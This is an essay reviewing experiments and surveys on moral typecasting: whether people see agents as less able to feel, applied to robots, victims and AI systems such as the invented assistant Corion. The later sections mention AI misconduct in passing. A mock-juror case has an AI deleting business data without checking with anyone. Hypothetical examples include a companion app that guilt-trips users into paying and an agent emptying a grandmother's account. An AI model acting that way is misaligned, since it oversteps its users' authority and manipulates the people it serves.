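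Wieringa and colleagues repeated the robot story with 429 people, then ran a slightly rewritten version with 677. They also measured mental agency separately. In some versions the robot, George, could detect and show emotions, and in others it could do neither. In the first experiment, George's caretaker, Dr. Richardson, either regularly re-oiled its circuits or stabbed a scalpel into its sensors out of envy of George's creator. In the second, Dr. Richardson was the creator and had grown bored with the upkeep. The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, with the rating for the harmed robot first in each cell.

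| Experiment and robot | Capacity for pain | Mental agency |
|---|---|---|
| First, with emotional abilities | 2.95, 2.61 | 4.13, 4.37 |
| First, without | 2.09, 1.84 | 4.13, 4.09 |
| Second, with emotional abilities | 2.73, 2.14 | 4.00, 4.20 |
| Second, without | 1.57, 1.34 | 3.69, 3.53 |

Harm raised ratings of the capacity for pain in all four comparisons, although most participants still disagreed that George could feel pain. Harm had no consistent effect on ratings of mental agency. Across the two robots in the second experiment, these averaged about 3.85 with the stabbing and 3.87 without it.

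In both experiments, the agency rating of the robot with emotional abilities fell by about a fifth of a point, while the other robot's rating rose slightly. Both drops are small enough to be due to chance. A defender of typecasting might still find them somewhat encouraging, because this was the robot that people could most easily see as a victim.

Neither experiment measured how much people would blame George for hurting someone, although typecasting makes its clearest prediction about blame. Researchers could test this by adding that George injures a visitor a month after the stabbing. They would need to mention that its sensors work again, because participants could otherwise easily attribute the injury to the damage.

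Wieringa and colleagues also found that, among participants who gave the same rating for pain, those who had read about the stabbing saw slightly less mind in George overall, by about 0.2 points. They suggest that people may see more pain in a victim but also deny the victim's mind to justify the harm.

The 0.2-point difference may simply result from comparing people with equal pain ratings. Someone who gives an unharmed robot 3 out of 7 for pain probably sees minds in machines readily, while someone else might give it a 3 only after reading that a man had stabbed it. The comparison therefore puts more people who readily see minds in machines on the unharmed side, which could produce the difference without any dehumanization. Without the adjustment for pain ratings, the stabbing made no detectable difference to how much mind people saw in the robot overall.

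### A burn, a taser and a flower

Küster and Swiderska used pictures instead of stories. Each of their 253 participants saw a computer-generated face, human or robotic, with or without a burn on one side. A hand either pointed a taser at the face or offered it a flower. Participants then rated the human's or robot's capacity for experience, including fear, pleasure and awareness of its surroundings.

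Participants rated the burned faces higher on experience. Averaged across the taser and flower versions, the human's rating rose from about 4.12 to 4.90 with the burn, and the robot's rose from about 2.13 to 2.35. The two increases did not differ significantly.

Based on the fifth experiment by Ward and colleagues, one would expect participants to attribute less mind to the burned human, not more. But the avatar may not have been a fair test. Even without a burn, it scored only slightly above the middle of the scale, so participants may not have seen it as a fully conscious person.

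The burn is also doubtful evidence about moral roles, because the picture doesn't show who caused it. A burn suggests skin that can hurt, whether it came from an attack or an accident. The pictures with a taser or a flower did show what someone intended, but perceived experience didn't differ significantly between them. Küster and Swiderska observe that this is compatible with dyadic completion, since both gestures make the face a patient. But no picture showed the face without a hand, so we can't tell whether either gesture had any effect.

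The victim did score higher on a measure of dehumanization with the taser than with the flower, which Küster and Swiderska take as support for the dehumanization view. But the measure included statements about treating the victim as an object or as a means to an end. Pointing a taser at someone's face is arguably treating them that way, so participants may have been describing the attacker's attitude rather than their own.

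Küster and Swiderska did not measure agency because they considered it a property of moral agents. This reasoning assumes part of what a test of typecasting needs to establish. Their experiment shows that visible injury can make a face seem more capable of feeling, but it can't show whether injury also makes the face seem less capable of acting.

Research on helping has the same gap. Banks cites *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* (Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa, 2017) as evidence that people typecast robots in written stories. In the story, a relative's housework robot breaks down and starts waving its arms. The 129 participants imagined that either they or the relative dealt with it, by repairing it or just moving it to the next room.

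Those who imagined repairing the robot themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than those who imagined moving it. When the relative did the work, the repair made no difference. Tanibe and colleagues also asked about planning, memory and self-control, but report no effect on agency. So people may see more feeling in a machine they have helped, but typecasting also predicts that they would see less agency in it.

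### Virtuous victims

There is much more evidence on human victims, but it mostly concerns their character. *Virtuous victims* (Jordan and Kouchaki, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 9,676 participants in total. In the story used most, a college student called Sarah has classmates over to study, and one of them, Gabrielle, looks something up on Sarah's iPad. One version ends there, and in the other Gabrielle later breaks in and steals the iPad.

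Sarah behaves the same way in both versions, but participants thought she was more moral and trustworthy when she was the victim of a theft. Jordan and Kouchaki found similar effects with most of their other stories. The table shows how much higher victims scored than people to whom nothing had happened, on scales from 1 to 9.

| What happened to the victim | More moral | More trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
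| An acquaintance rapes her | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| A classmate steals her iPad | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| A classmate berates him for owning a gun | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| A manager takes credit for an idea | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| A doctor recommends a harmful drug for profit | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A man continues his advances after she tells him to stop | 0.19 | 0.18 |

(The doctor's effect on trustworthiness and both figures in the last row were not statistically significant.)

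This seems to contradict typecasting, which implies that victims should seem less capable of both good and evil. A defender could reply that people also think of babies as innocent. Perhaps Sarah seemed moral because participants saw her as a passive victim and couldn't imagine her hurting anyone.

Jordan and Kouchaki could check whether people see victims as too passive to do wrong, because five of the experiments also asked how likely the person was to do good deeds, such as volunteering as a tutor, and bad ones, such as spreading mean gossip. People who saw victims as too passive would have predicted less bad behaviour from them. Being a victim changed predictions of bad behaviour by 0.05 points and of good behaviour by −0.03, and neither change was significant.

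These null results are also a problem for typecasting. If victims seem less able to do good or evil, people should presumably expect less of both from them. The confidence intervals allow a drop of at most 0.18 points in predicted good behaviour and 0.15 in predicted bad behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 9. Manoli and colleagues measured moral agency with predictions of this kind, and by that measure victims lose practically none. Victims also didn't seem less intelligent, and they seemed slightly more athletic, which is hard to reconcile with seeing them as passive.

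But people can blame someone less without changing how they expect her to behave. A participant might think Sarah is as likely to gossip as before, yet blame her less if she does because she has just lost her iPad. Gray and Wegner's later finding that victims receive less blame is therefore compatible with all of these results. The virtuous victim effect counts against the broad claim that victims seem less able to act, but it doesn't settle the narrower claim that they receive less blame.

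Oddly, participants called the victim more moral without expecting her to behave better. Their predictions could be shifted, since they did expect more good deeds when a description called the person moral and trustworthy outright. Jordan and Kouchaki propose that people see victims as good because doing so motivates them to help the victim and punish the wrongdoer, which often brings them social rewards.

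They tested this by having 801 people imagine working at an advertising agency where staff develop ideas in teams. Some imagined that they had criticized this system for encouraging the theft of ideas, and others that they had defended it. The critics rated a colleague as 0.58 points more moral when her manager stole her idea than when she kept the credit. The effect disappeared among the defenders, who had reason to play down the theft.

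Participants also rated the iPad's owner no more moral when an earthquake or a stray cat destroyed it than when nothing happened. If the higher ratings came from general sympathy for people who suffer a loss, these accidents should have raised them too. The results fit the idea that calling a victim moral is partly a way of taking her side against someone. If so, the higher ratings are weak evidence of how much moral agency people think she has.

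Another experiment by Jordan and Kouchaki is harder to reconcile with typecasting. Before reading about the stolen idea, some participants read that the victim was especially likely to volunteer, give money away and help her friends. They were about three points more willing to help her, and half a point more willing to punish the thief, than participants who read a less flattering description. A third group, who read that she was particularly competent, were also more willing to help her than those who read the less flattering description.

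On the typecasting view, a woman who does a lot of good should seem less in need of help, much as participants in a 2009 study gave Mother Teresa less of a pleasure drug. But people may help a generous colleague because they think she has earned it, even if they also think she would mind a theft less than most people would.

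## Whether describing an AI as autonomous costs it moral concern

If people see moral agents as less able to be moral patients, they should care less about an AI once they learn that it is autonomous. When Ladak and colleagues had people rate real AI systems, those who saw more mental agency in an AI also thought it more wrong to harm it, but we can't tell which opinion came first. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read about either an autonomous AI or one that depends on its users.

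The test also distinguishes between the theories better than stories about harmful AIs do, because only typecasting, interpreted broadly, predicts that autonomy alone will reduce moral concern for an AI.

### An assistant called Corion

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tested this in four preregistered experiments with 2,702 Americans. They define autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel. These roughly match mental agency and experience.

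The research began with three pilot studies, involving 374 people in total, to find out what "autonomy" and "sentience" mean to the public. People associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. Another group ranked the capacities that belong to each, and free will featured in both. Many people therefore already think of a sentient being as one that can choose. The third pilot tested the descriptions.

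The experiments used descriptions of Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarizes information. Each description had seven statements and a short example. In the autonomous version, Corion could turn itself on at any time. When a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, it turned itself on, switched its goal from doing calculations to reading about wind and heat, and kept reading for a long time. In the non-autonomous version, it stayed off until someone turned it on for a new calculation. When Corion was described as sentient, it felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content long afterwards, while the insentient Corion felt nothing.

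Everyone then read about Corion's day at work. The morning went well, but in the afternoon the boss told Corion that it was being blamed for a mistake and had to work overtime, while its colleagues could stop.

Participants rated Corion's autonomy, sentience and mind from 0 to 100. The remaining questions were about robots and AIs in general and used scales from 1 to 7. Six were about how people should treat them (for example, whether they deserve respect), three about whether fairness applies to them, three about whether they may be harmful, and three about banning advanced forms of AI.

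The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience, with about 250 people in each. The third (741 people) and fourth (1,451) varied both, so that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The fourth also dropped the words "autonomy" and "sentience" from the descriptions, in case they brought other ideas to mind.

### Concern rises with autonomy

In the first experiment, people who read about the autonomous Corion scored AIs about 0.6 points higher on the questions about treatment and 0.5 points higher on those about fairness. They also rated Corion's sentience about 30 points higher, although the description hadn't mentioned feeling. The sentience questions included whether Corion could feel pain, so this result is the opposite of what typecasting predicts for an agent.

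The table gives the average effect, in standard deviations, of each description across the experiments that used it. The averages weight each experiment by its sample size, and some of the effects were calculated from the published test statistics.

| Judgment | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Corion is autonomous | 2.9 | 0.56 |
| Corion is sentient | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| AIs deserve good treatment | 0.26 | 0.31 |
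| Fairness applies to AIs | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| AIs may be harmful | 0.16 | under 0.1 |

The effects on moral concern are much smaller than the overall effects Pauketat and colleagues report, which are 0.72 for autonomy and 0.92 for sentience. The overall effects combine all seven outcomes, including two ratings of how autonomous and how sentient Corion is. Those ratings were bound to change a great deal when the description said that Corion was autonomous or sentient.

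Sentience increased concern slightly more than autonomy did, but not in every experiment. On the treatment questions, autonomy had the larger effect in the first two experiments (0.44 against 0.24), sentience had the larger effect in the third (0.41 against 0.22), and the two were nearly equal in the fourth (0.28 against 0.24). The evidence that both increase concern is stronger than the evidence that one matters much more than the other.

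Describing Corion as sentient also made it seem more autonomous, raising ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points in the second experiment. Contrary to the broad reading of typecasting, people who learned that the assistant could feel thought it better able to control itself and choose its own goals. This effect was larger than the effect of autonomy on perceived sentience, and Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people may base their idea of autonomy on their idea of sentience. The effect can't be due to the word "sentience", because it was about as large in the fourth experiment, which didn't use the word, as in the third.

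Perhaps autonomy increased concern for Corion only by making it seem able to feel. The description gave Corion its own goals and motivations, and wanting something is close to feeling something. Desire was one of the capacities that counted as experience in the 2007 survey. Exploratory analyses in the paper suggest that perceived sentience explained some of the concern. Gray and Schein could accept this indirect effect, but it is incompatible with displacement, because agency would then increase the perceived ability to feel, which it is supposed to reduce.

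### Autonomy in an AI that already feels

If seeing an AI as an agent makes people see it less as a moral patient, describing Corion as autonomous should reduce moral concern for it more when it is sentient than when it is not, because a sentient AI should have more patiency to lose.

Autonomy helped the sentient Corion less than the insentient one. In the fourth experiment, the published statistics imply that autonomy raised the treatment ratings by about 0.40 standard deviations when Corion was insentient but only 0.09 when Corion was sentient. For the fairness questions, the figures were 0.35 and 0.01. The pattern was similar in the third experiment.

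This result is the paper's most favorable to typecasting, but it shows no gain in moral concern rather than a loss. People who already have one good reason to care about AIs may not need a second. About 700 people read about a sentient Corion, so the experiment could have missed a small loss, up to about 0.14 standard deviations, on the fairness questions. The description of an AI that feels but cannot act for itself may also have puzzled people, and Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that such an AI is harder to imagine than the other three.

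### Eleven features compared

*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, the older and more abstract experiment with 11 features, also found that autonomy increases moral concern. Its American participants each chose 13 times which of two "artificial beings" it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each description listed seven of the 11 features, most of them at one of three levels. Because the levels varied at random, the study could estimate each feature's effect averaged over all the others.

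The table shows how much more likely participants were to choose a being with each feature than a being without it, in percentage points.

| Feature | Somewhat | To a great extent |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 11.3 | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 10.1 | 22.1 |
| Recognizes emotions | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 9.9 | 17.6 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| Uses human language | 7.0 | 11.3 |
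| Behaves autonomously | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 5.5 | 9.1 |

A human-like body added 15.9 points compared with no body. Autonomy clearly increased moral concern, but its effect was one of the weakest, less than half that of expressing emotions. In *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, an earlier version of the paper, Ladak, Harris and Anthis point out that autonomy, language and intelligence all increased concern, whereas typecasting implies that they would reduce it.

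The result for moral judgment counts more strongly against typecasting than the result for autonomy. Acting on judgments about right and wrong is the closest feature to moral agency in either study, and it increased concern more than any other feature, though not significantly more than expressing emotions. Participants presumably imagined an AI that behaves well, but typecasting is supposed to apply to good agents as well as bad ones.

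This result is more striking because people had to choose between two AIs. Side-by-side comparisons, like those of 2009, can exaggerate a trade-off between agency and moral concern, but people still tended to protect the AI that was more of an agent.

However, they were choosing which AI it would be more wrong to harm, not which would suffer more. Someone might think it especially wrong to harm a conscientious AI because it deserves better. The researchers asked 20 other people to explain their choices, and almost half indicated that they had picked AIs whose features made them seem more human.

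Ladak, Harris and Anthis favor the explanation that people care about an AI to the extent that its mind, body and behaviour resemble a human's. This would explain why a human-like body matters even when the description already covers emotions and language. It explains the result for moral judgment less convincingly. They concede that moral judgment could be grouped either with refinement and higher thought or with warmth and the wish to do good. If their explanation is right, the first group should have a weak effect on moral concern and the second a strong one, so the result supports it only if moral judgment belongs in the second group.

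Ladak, Harris and Anthis expected trying to avoid damage to have a larger effect than it did, because it hints at pain. Perhaps people don't think much about suffering when they compare two lists of features. Drawing on Sytsma and Machery, Ladak and colleagues suggest that agency counts for more in abstract settings like this one, where people feel less empathy. Autonomy might therefore have a weaker effect for a robot that people can see and hear.

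### Whether threat cancels the gain

An AI that sets its own goals may also frighten people. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* cites an experiment in which people felt more negative about autonomous robots than about other robots, apparently because they saw the autonomous ones as a threat to jobs and human uniqueness.

Corion's autonomy similarly made participants more likely to think that AIs may be harmful in all three experiments that varied it, by about half a point in the first and less in the later ones. Sentience did so only in the second experiment. The same participants also answered the questions about moral concern, and autonomy still raised their concern even though it made AIs seem more threatening.

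The gain might have been larger without the threat. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that Corion is autonomous but cannot harm anyone, and seeing whether they show more moral concern than participants told only that it is autonomous.

Despite the threat, autonomy had no detectable effect on support for banning advanced AI in any of the experiments. Sentience increased support in the second experiment, reduced it in the third and made no difference in the fourth. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's release before the third experiment may have changed how people reacted.

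*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* proposes that because people see AIs as threatening, they may extend moral concern only to those that mean well. This would explain the strong effects of cooperation and moral judgment. If so, autonomy should increase concern for an AI that cooperates and reduce it for one that doesn't, since a hostile machine is more dangerous when nobody controls it.

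The earlier version of the paper tested whether the effect of each feature depended on the others and found no systematic evidence that it did, so cooperation seems to increase moral concern but not to be required for it. The paper also looked for a point at which more autonomy stops increasing concern. The step from "not at all" to "somewhat" autonomous added 6.2 points and the next step added 4.4, but the difference between these increases is small enough to be due to chance.

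A phrase in a table may not be enough to frighten people, though. Ladak, Harris and Anthis also note that participants may have taken "to a great extent" to mean about as much as a human. An AI that far exceeds human abilities could seem more threatening, but neither experiment described one.

### Autonomy is not a moral deed

Corion turns itself on and reads about the weather, which neither helps nor harms anyone. On the narrow reading of typecasting, there is no more reason to expect its autonomy to reduce moral concern than there was to expect booking flights to do so in 2009. These experiments are therefore evidence against only the broad reading.

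The story about Corion's working day may also have increased sympathy for the autonomous version. Every participant read that the boss blamed Corion and kept it at work. Overtime is a greater wrong to someone with plans of their own than to a calculator, so participants may have thought the autonomous Corion had more to lose. This can't be the whole explanation, because autonomy also increased concern in the experiment with 11 features, which didn't include such a story.

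A more serious limitation is that the questions about treatment and fairness concerned AIs in general, while typecasting is about how people see the individual agent. When Manoli and colleagues asked similar questions about both, the assistant's sabotage affected its own ratings more than those of AIs in general. Autonomy may likewise have affected concern for Corion more than concern for AIs in general. But people may also have thought better of AIs as a group while feeling that this particular one could look after itself.

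Some of the questions also suit an agent better than a patient, as do many on the scale that Banks used for robots. One is whether it is wrong to damage AIs without their consent, and only something that can make decisions can consent. The same problem affects research on rights. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 people about 11 rights that future autonomous machines might have. According to Pauketat and colleagues, describing the machines as autonomous increased support for rights such as free speech, which are of little use to something with no views of its own.

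The ratings of Corion's sentience avoid both problems because they concern Corion itself and its capacity to feel. One earlier experiment found that more autonomous systems seemed more competent and more capable of agency, but found no effect of autonomy on how warm or how able to feel they seemed. Pauketat and colleagues incorrectly cite it as evidence that autonomy reduces both, which would support typecasting. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) likewise found that people see AI systems as more competent when they operate independently of humans, and as warmer when their interests align with human interests. Independence and warmth may therefore have different sources, so one need not reduce the other.

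The Corion scenario could easily be used to test the narrow theory by asking people whether Corion deserved the blame for the mistake and how much it minded the overtime. Pauketat and colleagues didn't ask either question. If people blamed the autonomous Corion more and also thought it minded less, they would be trading responsibility off against feeling in the same AI.

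## What typecasting could explain in public judgments of AI standing

Few people are convinced that today's AI can feel, but many are unsure. In late 2024, the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, asked a sample of 1,099 Americans that closely matched the US census whether sentient robots or AIs already exist. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report that 17 percent said yes, 45 percent said no and 38 percent weren't sure.

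The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* covers more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, surveyed during 2025. About one in three thought that their AI might be conscious. That is a larger share than agreed that sentient AI exists, but it is easier to agree that something might be conscious, and the samples also came from different countries.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked respondents for probabilities instead. In May 2024, the median American adult gave a 5 percent chance that some AI system already had subjective experience, which the survey defined as including perception and feelings such as pleasure and pain. The median estimate was 30 percent for 2034 and 60 percent for 2100.

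The same 825 adults also considered an AI they were confident had subjective experience. A strong majority agreed that it should have responsibilities, such as being held accountable for its actions and treating others well. Support for protecting it was weaker. More people agreed than disagreed that it should be respected and protected by law, but they were divided on whether to protect its welfare for its own sake. They were much less willing to protect it than to protect animals or the environment, and about as willing to protect it as to protect businesses.

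In the Sentience Institute's surveys, support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58 percent in 2021 to 62 percent in 2023 (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*) and 66 percent in 2024. People could support a ban to protect AIs from suffering or to protect humans from AIs, so these figures don't show how much people care about AIs. Fear probably plays a part, since 59 percent of the adults surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues thought that AIs with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without.

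The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that, in a round of more than 1,000 people, most thought the companies that build AI agents should answer for them. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Trust in AI's moral judgment is also low. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 23 percent of Americans trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, compared with 47 percent who trusted it to provide accurate information.

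### Whether people meet AI as a doer

Moral typecasting may explain why people rate AI's capacity to feel as low. People encounter AI as something that acts, for example by answering questions, driving cars or deleting files. If they see those who act as less able to suffer, they will see little capacity for suffering in AI, even if an AI is in fact suffering. Evidence about the AI could not easily correct that mistake.

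Everyday language gives some evidence that people encounter AI as an agent. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that ChatGPT is the grammatical agent in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France". They think such sentences may strengthen the habit of seeing AI as human-like without causing it. But people can describe something as an agent without holding it responsible, as when they say that the wind slammed a door.

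Polls about danger suggest that people more often picture AI as a tool for doing harm than as the wrongdoer. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* found that 52 percent of Americans worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Both results can hold, since someone can fear both and fear human misuse more. But typecasting applies only to the extent that people see the AI itself as the wrongdoer.

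Most of what AI does, such as working on spreadsheets, is neither good nor evil, so on the narrow reading of typecasting, this work shouldn't make an AI seem less sensitive.

Emotional support comes closer to a good deed. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey, two-thirds of respondents said they use AI for emotional support at least once a month. If people see helpers as less able to feel, these users should be especially reluctant to see feeling in the chatbots that comfort them. Yet 36.3 percent of respondents had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. This is only weak evidence against typecasting, because the question combined these two experiences, and a chatbot can seem to understand sadness without seeming able to be sad.

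There is even less evidence that seeing an AI as an agent leads people to see it as unable to feel. In research, people saw more feeling in a robot that tried to help a falling man than in one that did nothing, and describing an AI as autonomous made it seem more sentient. People do grant an AI less moral standing when it behaves badly, but the dehumanization view explains that equally well.

### Beliefs about machines

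People may give AI low ratings for feeling because it is a machine. McCarthy argues in the October 2026 column *Does AI Deserve Human Rights?* that nobody can be cruel to a toaster, because inanimate objects don't feel pain, and that the same is true of a computer program. This argument doesn't depend on anything the program does, so it would apply equally to a program that had never run.

This explanation fits the ratings by Ladak and colleagues, in which ChatGPT scored no higher than a rock for capacity to feel. If people deny feeling both to machines that act and to objects that do nothing, then acting can't be the main reason they deny it to machines.

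People may also think chatbots have no feelings because chatbots tell them so. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, asked several current systems whether they were conscious, and many said no. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered that it had no feelings or inner life. Comșa, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks this answer very probably reflects how the developers trained the model rather than a genuine self-assessment. Users who believe such an answer will rate the chatbot low for feeling, whether it is helpful, harmful or useless.

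Banks and Li also had participants talk for 15 minutes to Jackie, an AI meant to keep them company rather than do a job. Afterwards, participants rated Jackie's capacity to feel at 2.29 out of 7, almost the same as the 2.31 they had given AI in general beforehand. So they seemed to see little capacity to feel even in an AI whose role was personal connection. But a 15-minute chat with an unfamiliar AI may be too short to change people's minds.

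Typecasting also looks too weak to explain such low ratings. In the 2009 experiments, the largest effect of a deed on perceived pain was in the story of the environmental protester, where the average answer was 0.84 points from the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7. That is 14 percent of the scale's range. Among the AIs that Ladak and colleagues studied, the one rated highest for experience was the robot puppy Jennie, and it still scored 80 points out of 100 below an adult human. If typecasting lowered an AI's score by 14 points, it would account for

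14/80 ≈ 18 percent

of this gap. The calculation is crude, because the 2009 scale compared two men and the later one rated each entity separately. But typecasting would need to be several times stronger for AIs than for people to explain most of the gap.

Doubts that AI can feel don't fully explain why people support protecting it less than animals, though. Dreksler and colleagues told respondents to assume they were confident an AI had subjective experience, and support for protecting it still fell well short of support for protecting animals. If those doubts were the only reason, this assumption should have closed much of the gap.

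Typecasting could explain the remaining gap, since businesses received about as much support as AI, and people see businesses more as agents than as patients. But people may also give priority to living things, or find it hard to imagine a machine that feels. Some may have imagined an AI with feelings much fainter than a dog's. The environment also received far more support than AI, and few people think a forest feels anything, so the question about protection measured more than sympathy for suffering.

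Researchers could separate these explanations by describing an AI that feels pain and varying only its history. In different versions, it would have rescued people, sorted photographs or never been switched on. If people protected the rescuer least, that would be evidence of typecasting. If they gave all three similar protection, but less than they gave a dog, the cause would have to be something about machines.

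### Biased judgments can be correct

Even if typecasting lowers the public's ratings of AI standing, the public may still be right. A juror who distrusts a witness because of his accent is reasoning badly, but the witness may be lying. Similarly, someone whose only reason for denying that ChatGPT suffers is that it seems like an agent may be correct that it doesn't suffer.

Nobody knows what AIs feel, if anything, so nobody can show that the public is mistaken. Comșa argues that researchers can't currently answer this question because they have no accepted theory of consciousness, even for humans. The next best option is to compare the public with experts. Dreksler and colleagues put the same questions to 582 AI researchers, and the median researcher gave a 1 percent chance that an AI system already had subjective experience, lower than the public's 5 percent. By this standard, the public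 isn't unusually dismissive. But AI researchers aren't authorities on consciousness, and they too encounter AI as something that performs tasks, so they might share any bias the public has.

A juror who distrusts an accent can't tell an honest witness with that accent from a dishonest one, because he would distrust both. The strongest version of the worry about AI is similar. People would be slow to notice if a future system began to suffer, whether or not they are right about today's systems.

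A small bias could then change whether someone gives an AI any moral consideration. The median adult in the same survey wanted to be 67 percent confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it any. If typecasting lowered a person's confidence from 70 to 65 percent, they would fall below that threshold, whereas someone who started at 5 percent would already be below it.

Other biases push in the opposite direction. Freire and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression that fluent, responsive text must have a mind behind it, much as people see faces in clouds. A chatbot that describes its own distress eloquently could produce this impression whether or not it feels anything. Nobody has compared the sizes of the two biases, so we can't tell from typecasting alone whether people see too little feeling in AI or too much.

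### When the AI looks like the victim

Typecasting could also lead people to let an AI off too lightly, if they come to see it as a victim.

Suppose a chatbot gives a customer dangerous medical advice, and the company responds that malicious users had bullied and tricked the chatbot for weeks. In this account, the chatbot is a victim and the users are the wrongdoers. The company has almost no role, even though it chose to release a chatbot that strangers could manipulate.

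There is evidence for only part of this risk. Reading that someone had stabbed a robot led people to attribute slightly more capacity for pain to it but about the same mental agency, and the researchers didn't measure blame. People also don't seem to treat the capacity to feel as an excuse, since a strong majority of those surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues would hold an AI with feelings accountable. However, an AI that can feel hasn't necessarily been wronged, and people who think AIs in general should be accountable may still excuse a particular one after hearing a sad story about it.

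The risk of unwarranted concern has better support, because it requires only that people see more feeling in a victim. A companion app could tell users that it will be lonely if they cancel, and those who believe it may keep paying to spare feelings it doesn't have. Comșa lists manipulation among the dangers of attributing minds to AI. Correcting the belief may not always help, since one in five people the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed would rely on an AI's emotional support even if they knew it wasn't genuine.

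### Who the mock jurors blamed

The mock-juror study by Nguyen and colleagues is the most recent detailed research on how people blame AI. Each of the 199 participants judged two of four accidents involving generative AI. They first decided which of four parties were at fault: the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. They then divided 100 percent of the fault among these four parties.

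The table shows how often participants gave the AI any fault in each case.

| Case | What happened | AI given some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A scammer clones a woman's voice from her online videos | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with kidney problems follows an AI diet plan that a friend gave him | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor gives an unpublished manuscript to an AI, which reveals it | 39.6% |
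| Data loss | An AI deletes unprotected business data | 37.1% |

Participants blamed the AI most often when its own action caused the damage. One gave it 65 percent of the fault for the data loss because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first." In the other two cases, a person used the AI's output in a harmful or careless way. This suggests that whether people see AI as a doer or a tool depends on the accident.

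Some participants may instead have blamed the AI as a way of blaming its maker, because the researchers wrote the manuscript and data cases so that the company had also contributed to the harm. One participant partly blamed the AI for the leak, but less than they might have, because it was "up to the deployer to teach it that."

The researchers then removed the AI as an option and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three. One participant had first given the victim 10 percent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. If the participant had held the company responsible for its product, the AI's 15 percent would have moved to the company, raising its share to 55 percent. Instead, the participant gave the victim 25 percent, the company 30 and the user 45.

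In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, participants moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user. Much of this was rescaling, in which the other parties' shares all grew in proportion. But in 26 of 95 judgments, the victim's or user's share grew by more than rescaling explains, and the company's by less. (The other two judgments had put all the fault on the AI, so there were no other shares to rescale.) In a final phase, the researchers explained various legal rules about compensation, but few verdicts changed.

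Participants blamed victims, even though typecasting implies that victims should receive less blame. In the weight-loss case, they assigned the victim an average of 64 percent of the fault once the AI was out of consideration. But he had ignored a warning to see a doctor, and the researchers had written the case to make him about half responsible. The study did not include an equally careless person who was unharmed, so it can't show whether being a victim reduced his share of the blame.

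Participants' ratings of agency and experience in the AI they used every day predicted little about how they had divided the fault. The correlation with the AI's share of the fault was 0.12 for agency (95 percent confidence interval −0.02 to 0.25) and 0.11 for experience (−0.04 to 0.26).

If people treat blame and feeling as a trade-off, those who see more feeling in AI should blame it less. The interval for the correlation between perceived feeling and blame includes negative values, but only tiny ones. Both correlations were positive, as the general-mind view predicts, but too weak to rule out chance.

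The test was a weak one, however. Two-thirds of participants gave AI zero for both pain and pleasure, so there was little variation for blame to follow. The agency score was noisy, with a reliability of 0.60. Correcting for that noise would raise the correlation to about

0.12/√0.60 ≈ 0.15,

which is still small. More importantly, someone may think that the chatbot they use every day plans poorly and still believe that the system in the story made a decision.

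The researchers also recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis gave their 2024 survey to 1,510 Prolific users as well as to their main sample, and the Prolific users saw less mind in AI and showed less moral concern for it. Sixty-four percent of the Prolific users said that sentient AI doesn't exist, compared with 45 percent of the main sample. A more representative sample might therefore have given fewer zeros for pain and pleasure.

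### As AI agents act more on their own

An AI agent might pay a family's bills, book their travel and deal with their bank, with less supervision each year. On the general-mind view, the family will see more mind in it, and so will hold it more responsible and think it more wrong to mistreat it. On the broad reading of typecasting, they will hold it more responsible but care less about how anyone treats it.

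The narrow reading predicts no change until the agent does something that the family sees as right or wrong. They would praise it if it stopped a fraudster from emptying the grandmother's account and blame it if it emptied the account, but in both cases they would think it less able to suffer. The dehumanization view predicts that the agent would seem less able to suffer only if it stole the money, and that it would then also seem less rational and self-controlled.

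People who deny that morality reduces to an agent and a patient wouldn't expect public judgments of AI to follow a single trend. Suppose an AI imitates a grandmother's late husband to keep her company, and she enjoys it. Her family might find this disrespectful to the dead man without thinking it harms her. A poll with questions only about harm and suffering would not record their objection.

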